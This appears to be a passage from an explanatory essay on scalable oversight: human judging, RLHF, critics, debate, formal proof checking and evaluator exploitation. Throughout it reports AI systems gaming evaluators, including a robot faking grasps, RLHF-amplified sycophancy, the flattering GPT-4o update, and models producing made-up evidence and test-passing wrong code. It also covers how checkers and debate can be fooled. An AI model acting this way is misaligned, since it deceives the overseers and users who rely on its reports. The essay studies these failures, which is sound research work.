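However, the judges were not randomly assigned to learn the element, so those who could do it may have differed in other ways. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* also questions Pizzera's explanation that judges use memories of their own movements. Doing the skill may just have taught them what to look for. If so, evaluators may not need to be able to do the skill themselves, because they could perhaps learn what to look for from good instructions, as the novice chick sexers did.

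*Exploring the influence of judging experience on individual differences in figure skating* reports that a later study of the vault by Pizzera and others also found no significant difference in accuracy between judges who could do the skill and those who couldn't. Judges with higher licences did judge better. *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making*, a study of aerobic gymnastics, found that experienced judges were more accurate than less experienced ones, though the groups also differed in age.

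Watching a sport for years may not be enough to judge it well. Pizzera describes a study in which people watched football clips and decided whether a player had been fouled or had dived. Referees and skilled players did best. Fans who used wheelchairs, and so had watched a lot of football without playing it, did no better than novices. In a pole-vaulting study, spectators were less accurate than both judges and athletes at spotting whether a vaulter had illegally steadied the bar. Some of those judges had also been athletes, so it is hard to tell whether judging or vaulting experience helped them.

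Together, these studies suggest that evaluators need some relevant practice but don't need to be able to do the task themselves. Athletes get this practice from doing the skill, and judges can get it from training and from marking performances. This is a problem for tasks that no person has done or judged before.

The reliability needed from each judgement depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose nine evaluators each pick the better of two clips 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will be right 90% of the time. A reward model benefits similarly from combining thousands of judgements, and can become more consistent than the people who trained it. But if all nine evaluators overlook the same fault, the majority vote will miss it too. Shared mistakes like this are more likely when nobody on the panel can do the task.

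### What training has done with people's judgements

OpenAI's work on summaries is the best-known early evidence that training can use judgement outside robotics. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected over 64,000 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and then used it to train language models, much as Christiano and colleagues had trained Hopper.

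Evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the smaller model's advantage came from length, because evaluators liked longer summaries. Even after an adjustment for length, another model trained on judgements, larger than the first, won about 65% of its comparisons.

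However, the people who beat the imitating model and lost to the other one were the Reddit users who had written the posts. Many had dashed off a line or two for their readers, so beating them doesn't show that the model could write a better summary than its evaluators could. The team also found that training too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse, an early case of overoptimisation.

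Later work compared language models with stronger competitors. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) hired freelance writers to summarise news articles. Evaluators rated summaries by a language model trained to follow instructions about as good as the writers'. By then, general-purpose language models could routinely summarise text.

For mathematics and programming, developers have since relied more on automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program against tests. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which is roughly that the easier it is to verify the result of a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Nobody has measured this relationship, but it explains why progress has been so fast on tasks with an easy and exact check, which need no human judgement of each attempt.

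Training can also exploit the evaluator's mistakes. In the discussion of *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant objects that a system optimised to produce research that looks promising to reviewers will also get credit for research that fools them. On this view, evaluation isn't really easier than generation once a system is optimised against the evaluator. The calculation with 100 attempts doesn't account for this problem. It is the same problem as overoptimisation, except that training exploits a person's mistakes instead of a reward model's. To answer the objection, defenders would have to show that people can still judge the attempts that such training selects, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

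### Judging proofs that nobody else could find

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. If such claims are right, mathematicians now have to judge proofs that they had tried for years to find.

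OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step in a Lean proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, so a program can check the proof by applying those rules, regardless of the idea behind it or who wrote it. This is about as close as research gets to the ideal case of checking being easier than finding. Finding a formal proof below a given length is a problem in NP.

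However, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a formal version. OpenAI has said the others may contain errors. The day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 more. One day of scrutiny is far too little to estimate how many mistakes remain.

An earlier test shows how hard it can be to judge a proof without a formal check. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The company had been confident in one proof that experts later judged incorrect. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five of the ten were likely right, and experts were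 still reviewing several others.

A Lean proof removes most of this difficulty because the computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement expresses the theorem people care about. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) makes this point about an earlier set of OpenAI results.

A formal statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are hard to see. When Lean subtracts counting numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative counting numbers. Its standard library also defines division by zero as zero. Someone who forgets these conventions could write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but means something else. They could also include contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. In either case, the proof would still pass Lean's check.

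Critics of the principle make a similar point about software. Programmers can use formal methods to prove that code meets a specification, but writing an exact specification is often as hard as writing the code. Mathematics has an advantage here, since a theorem may take three lines to state and 100 pages to prove. A mathematician who could never have found the proof may still be able to read the statement, although it can depend on a long chain of definitions.

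People also have to judge whether a correct result is new or important. After OpenAI published ten results in August, mathematicians who examined one of them found it less novel than it had first appeared. Scientific American reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the 2019 paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Somebody noticed the connection because they knew the earlier work, and checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed it.

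People also need to take responsibility for the results. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's researchers took responsibility for the correctness of proofs that a model had generated. They had also helped to write up the proofs and formalise them in Lean. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), OpenAI's independent advisory group on mathematics described the October release as the start of a process, because people need time to understand the work and relate it to what they already know.

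### Help from critics

Few tasks have an automatic checker like Lean, so researchers have looked for other ways to help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire codebase. People often miss bugs when they review a program. But if another model points to a line and explains what might be wrong with it, a programmer can decide much more easily whether it is a bug. This applies the principle a second time, since checking a criticism should be easier than finding the fault.

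Two OpenAI experiments support this. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in a summary when they read a model's criticisms of it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

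The code critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a programmer to change code that worked. People who used the critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone and found a similar number of real ones. But a critic can help only with faults it can describe. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes recognise a flawed answer without being able to say what was wrong with it, much like people with tacit knowledge.

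### Debate between two models

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed giving the evaluator two models that argue for opposite answers. Suppose one model gives a total for a column of a million numbers and the other says the total is wrong. A person would need weeks to check the whole sum, so the first model states the total for each half, and the second says which of these is wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the evaluator only has to check that one.

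The team proved that debate can greatly extend what an evaluator can judge. With advice from one model, an evaluator who can only make quick checks can settle problems in NP. With two debaters who both play as well as possible, the same evaluator can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof also assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the final step.

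Experiments with people have produced mixed results. Many use questions about a long story that the debaters have read and the evaluator hasn't. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed evaluators arguments for two answers, followed by counterarguments. The evaluators did no better with these arguments than without them.

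Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people who knew a story debate questions about it in front of evaluators who didn't know it. The evaluators got 84% of the answers right, compared with 74% when they talked to only one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human evaluators got 88% right after a debate and 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as evaluators improved from 48% to 76%.

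These evaluators could understand the story but hadn't read it. A debater could settle many disagreements by quoting the text, and in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the software marked genuine quotations. This is quite different from judging a proof that one couldn't follow even with every page available. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, debate clearly beat answering without help when the debaters had information that the evaluator lacked. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the results were mixed.

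Evaluators may also start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall compared with the adviser. People with mainstream beliefs improved by 15.2%, but sceptics by only 4.7%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging about large differences in ability. The team had stronger and weaker models compete in four games that represent supervision, and estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a model 400 Elo points above it in general ability. A chess player facing the same gap would expect to score about 9%. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 10.0% in finding a hidden flaw in code, and 13.5% and 9.4% in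 the other two games. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These estimates come from fitted curves, and games are only a rough model of real supervision, but they suggest that debate makes the evaluator's job easier than some alternatives do, though it does not make it safe.

Debate also has a theoretical weakness, which Christiano helped to identify. In the example of the million numbers, the second model can always say which half contains the mistake. But with a complicated argument, an honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by making the argument so long and tangled that neither debater can find that step. The evaluator then sees a detailed case on one side and a vague objection on the other.

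Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second model no longer has to find a particular mistake. They prove that honesty can be a winning strategy, but only for arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates are slightly off. A long proof may not qualify, because one wrong sign can invalidate it.

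## Performances that only look right

The 2017 project that taught Hopper to backflip also tried to train a robot to grasp an object. OpenAI reported that the robot instead moved its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators were watching a flat picture, in which a hand in front of an object can look much the same whether or not it is touching the object.

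The robot could learn this behaviour without intending to deceive anyone. In some early clips, the hand probably passed in front of the object by chance, and evaluators preferred these clips because the robot seemed closer to a grasp. The reward model then learned to score such positions highly, and the policy learned to reach them. These positions are also easier to reach than a real grasp, because the hand only has to be somewhere between the camera and the object.

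The robot was rewarded when the evaluator believed it had grasped the object, which is what the evaluator wanted only if they could tell real grasps from fake ones. Suppose the robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts to grasp the object, and the evaluator approves of 95% of real grasps and 10% of failed attempts. Trying to grasp then earns approval 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 61% of the time. If the robot can hold its hand in front of the object every time, and this fools the evaluator two times in three, faking earns approval 67% of the time. The evaluator would then train the robot to fake, despite catching a third of the fakes. If the robot could grasp the object almost every time, trying to grasp would earn approval much more often than faking, so evaluators need to be best at spotting fakes when the real task is hardest.

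The same problem arises with lying. *Reward Function Design*, a post on how to choose rewards for future AI systems, points out that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. If evaluators miss some lies, "don't get caught" fits the rewards better than "don't lie". The post predicts that advanced systems trained on rewards for visible behaviour will pretend to cooperate. That prediction depends on assumptions about how such systems would generalise, but the point about the rewards already applied to the robot hand.

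OpenAI fixed the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. Evaluators could then see that the hand was in the wrong place and choose other clips. But someone had to notice the fake grasp before anyone would think to add the lines, and an evaluator who was fooled by it had nothing to report. Leike and colleagues wrote that repeated feedback lets a person "spot and correct any undesired behaviours", but this is true only of behaviour that the person recognises as undesired.

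### What reliable recognition requires

Evaluators need to see the facts that matter, so the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* left out the penalties for joint torque. In one task, the robot had to keep a pendulum upright, but the pendulum was sometimes off the side of the screen. The instructions told evaluators to prefer a clip that showed the pendulum hadn't fallen to one where they couldn't see it. This rule was sensible because the robot lost reward when it moved out of view. If evaluators had pressed "can't tell" instead, the software would have discarded the pair of clips, and the robot would have lost no reward for hiding the pendulum.

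A clip also has to show enough of what is going on. The team suspected that training on human answers failed in Qbert because the clips were short. When the answers came from a program with access to the score, the policy eventually played nearly as well as one trained on the score itself, though it learned more slowly. This suggests that the clips contained enough information for a judge that could interpret them, and that people often couldn't. Some clips started after the player had died, and evaluators had to treat these as average play.

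The evaluator must also understand the task, which is why the Atari evaluators played each game before judging it. They were instructed to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. This makes sense for someone who is slightly unsure, since their answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. But the "can't tell" button doesn't help someone who doesn't know they are missing something, and the people judging the robot hand may have felt quite certain.

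These conditions have to hold for the behaviour that training produces, as well as for ordinary attempts. An evaluator could correctly judge 99% of the clips of a robot moving at random, because its hand rarely blocks the view, and still misjudge nearly every clip of the trained robot.

### Error, bias and exploitation

An evaluator may prefer the worse of two clips because of a random mistake, such as pressing the wrong key, or a persistent bias, such as a taste for long or flattering answers. Or training may have selected the behaviour because it gets approval it doesn't deserve. A single wrong judgement looks the same in each case. Collecting more comparisons cancels out random mistakes but not a bias that evaluators share, and behaviour that exploits a mistake can get worse as training continues.

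Training can exploit honest mistakes in two ways. When the number of comparisons is limited, random errors leave the reward model overrating some behaviour, and overoptimisation then reinforces that behaviour. Mistakes can also depend on the situation. The evaluators misjudged depth whenever the robot's hand was in a certain place, and the robot controlled where its hand was, so it could win approval by hovering its hand in front of an object even though nobody preferred that.

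A bias is easier to exploit because it is consistent, and it can be hard to detect in ordinary ratings. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), the messages that users rated highly averaged 2,123 characters, compared with 1,275 for those they rated poorly. However, the correlation between length and rating was only 0.07, and the longer messages may have been more useful. This is weak evidence that people like length for its own sake, but even a slight preference can have a large effect once a system trains on it.

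Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. They analysed an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training raises the reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

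original probability × exp(*k* × reward)

where *k* measures how hard training pushes towards a high reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before training, and evaluators choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a reward difference of about 0.5. If *k* is 2, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(1), or 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. If *k* is 6, training multiplies them by exp(3), or 20, and the model agrees 90% of the time. A mild bias in the evaluators can therefore become the model's normal behaviour without any change in their preference.

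Training of this kind can't amplify behaviour that the original model never shows, so it would have nothing to amplify in a model that is certain of the facts whatever the user believes. The strength of evaluators' preferences also matters, not just which answer they usually prefer. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average difference in reward favours correction. A few very highly scored answers can also reverse the result when training optimises strongly for reward.

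To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where endorsements had scored higher on average, and less common on the rest.

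This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the reward model's preference predicted the direction of the change. It also shows that optimisation can make a model more honest where the reward favours correction. But across all the questions, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it started from. The mathematics assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and the researchers requested the two kinds of answer, so the percentages may not match what users would see.

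Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example with a difference of 0.5, the penalty would be 0.5, and the model would still agree 30% of the time. But to apply the penalty, somebody has to know which beliefs are false and recognise subtle endorsement, and training could exploit mistakes in that check too. They did not test the correction in training.

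### Evaluators misled by trained models

A model might exploit the reward model without fooling a person who looked at the result. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would be fooled too.

In one task, a language model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and did not tell participants whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

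They trained the story model on two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other learned from the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Since their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available.

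| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used all three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

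After training, the story model produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

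The evidence about people is quite strong, but the claim that ordinary training caused the problem is much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that in the story task, the software cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right, and the model could learn to sound convincing even when it couldn't find the right answer.

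Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but changing the model also affected the result.

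They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, in which the software had cut off about a third of the problems. Wen's team defended the design by saying that real evaluators often have limited information too. That is true of some evaluators, but a company that wanted correct answers would surely let its reward model read the story. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when the judge can't check an answer and the model can't find it, which is an extreme version of the problem with the robot hand.

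### The flattering GPT-4o

A clearer case from ordinary use came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

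The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This assessment did not come from an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed.

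OpenAI's test results before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

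The testers seem to have recognised a fault that they couldn't fully describe, and OpenAI gave more weight to numbers that measured something else. OpenAI also had a written description of the behaviour it wanted, which discouraged sycophancy, but a rule against flattery has little effect if the rewards favour it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals were so different from the ones it wanted.

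The people rating these answers had also written the questions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this could make sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. An independent evaluator is less likely to hold the same belief, but might still choose a flattering answer because it seems kinder. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish users' ratings from hired evaluators' ratings, and accept that training on users' ratings has misled people in practice.

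OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy in future and would block a release over behaviour problems even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. These changes should help with faults that testers notice. But they depend on testers disliking flattery that users like, so flattery subtle enough to please the testers too would still get through.

### Better views and more evaluators

The white lines fixed a problem caused by missing information, and similar repairs can work for language models. *ContextRL* (2026) collected 30,000 wrong answers that an automatic judge had accepted and had several models judge them again. The more reference information the models received, the more errors they caught. The researchers also trained a model on data in which up to 30% of the answers had been wrongly accepted. As that share rose, the model did worse on most tests, especially those of reasoning.

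But a better view helps only with the facts it reveals. With the lines in place, a robot might put its hand around the object without gripping it. The evaluator would then need to see the finger pressure, and somebody would first have to realise this. Evaluators can also have more information than they can use. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole story but still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, because three minutes was not long enough to check it.

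Adding evaluators corrects careless mistakes but not shared ones. In Wen and colleagues' three experiments, the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators, so the problem was widespread. A majority vote could even make the result worse. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were right 41.5% of the time on average. If nine people each had that chance of being right and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be right only about 30% of the time.

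Adding evaluators who can see something different would probably help more than adding evaluators who see the same thing. One person watching the robot hand from the side would catch a fake that nine people watching from the front would miss. Critics and debating models can help in a similar way, provided somebody can check the faults they point out.

### Judging after the consequences

Evaluators can also expose a fake by waiting to see the outcome. If the clip of the robot hand had continued until the robot tried to lift the object, the hand would have come up empty. Similarly, evaluators can judge advice after acting on it.

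Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with language models that helped customers choose between three products. Only the model could see a table of each product's features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature they needed scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a $400 product would have done scored 0.8.

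When the models trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases. Eventually the average score was negative, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the model claimed that two of the three televisions had it when none did.

The researchers then simulated what happened after the purchase and collected ratings once the outcome was known. Satisfaction and purchase quality both rose, and the model told customers that no television had 8K resolution. It also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although its training had covered only shopping. The simulation didn't use the text of the model's advice to produce the outcome, so the model couldn't earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic.

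A language model played the customers and rated the advice during this training, so the results don't show how real people would rate it. But in a separate study, people who used the models trained with delayed ratings made better choices and were more satisfied. Consequences are easy to simulate in a shop with a complete table of products, but nobody can simulate a career change or a course of medical treatment as reliably. Liang and colleagues argue that a model has no incentive to distort the simulation's mistakes, which seems right, but the model could still learn to recommend whatever the simulation wrongly predicts will turn out well.

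*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that users' first assessments of a language model's answers often differed from their later ones. It suggests that immediate ratings may be too high because people notice fluent writing before they find out whether the answer was useful. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) similarly argues that ratings from a single conversation favour agreement and reassurance over what helps the user in the long run.

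In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help, but satisfaction still depends on what the user believes about the outcome. Someone flattered into believing their business plan is brilliant may stay satisfied until the business fails, and may then blame the economy. Waiting helps only if the evaluator learns of the consequences and connects them with the advice. It also comes too late when advice causes serious harm the first time someone follows it.

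### Measuring without the evaluator

An independent measurement can detect a fake performance that every evaluator accepts. A sensor in the robot's fingers could detect whether they were touching the object, and a full set of tests showed that the programs written by Wen and colleagues' trained models were wrong. When the researchers trained models directly on correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This result is also the best evidence that the faulty reward caused the misleading behaviour, since the training method was otherwise much the same.

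Measurements also have errors, and training can exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, reports that one language model used to mark mathematics accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct answers. In another test, one accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

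Some of the mistakes are easy to trigger. Llama-3-70B accepted answers consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. Current models may be harder to fool than these older ones, but the review found that larger judges were not reliably safer. In another experiment it describes, a model was trained on rewards from a checker that scored each step of its reasoning. When researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the apparent improvement was in the wording.

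A measurement that stays out of training is harder to exploit. Developers can train on one set of tests and keep another to check the result, much as OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy before releasing it. But each time they change the training until a bad result on the second set improves, they optimise against that set too, though more slowly.

Detecting misleading answers from a model's internal activity would avoid the need to judge the answers themselves. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs under certain conditions, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Perhaps their model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, because it had learned to write programs that pass simple tests without learning to tell them from correct ones.

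Independent measurement is also least available for the tasks where people most need to rely on judgement. A sensor can confirm that a hand is touching an object, but not that a backflip is elegant.
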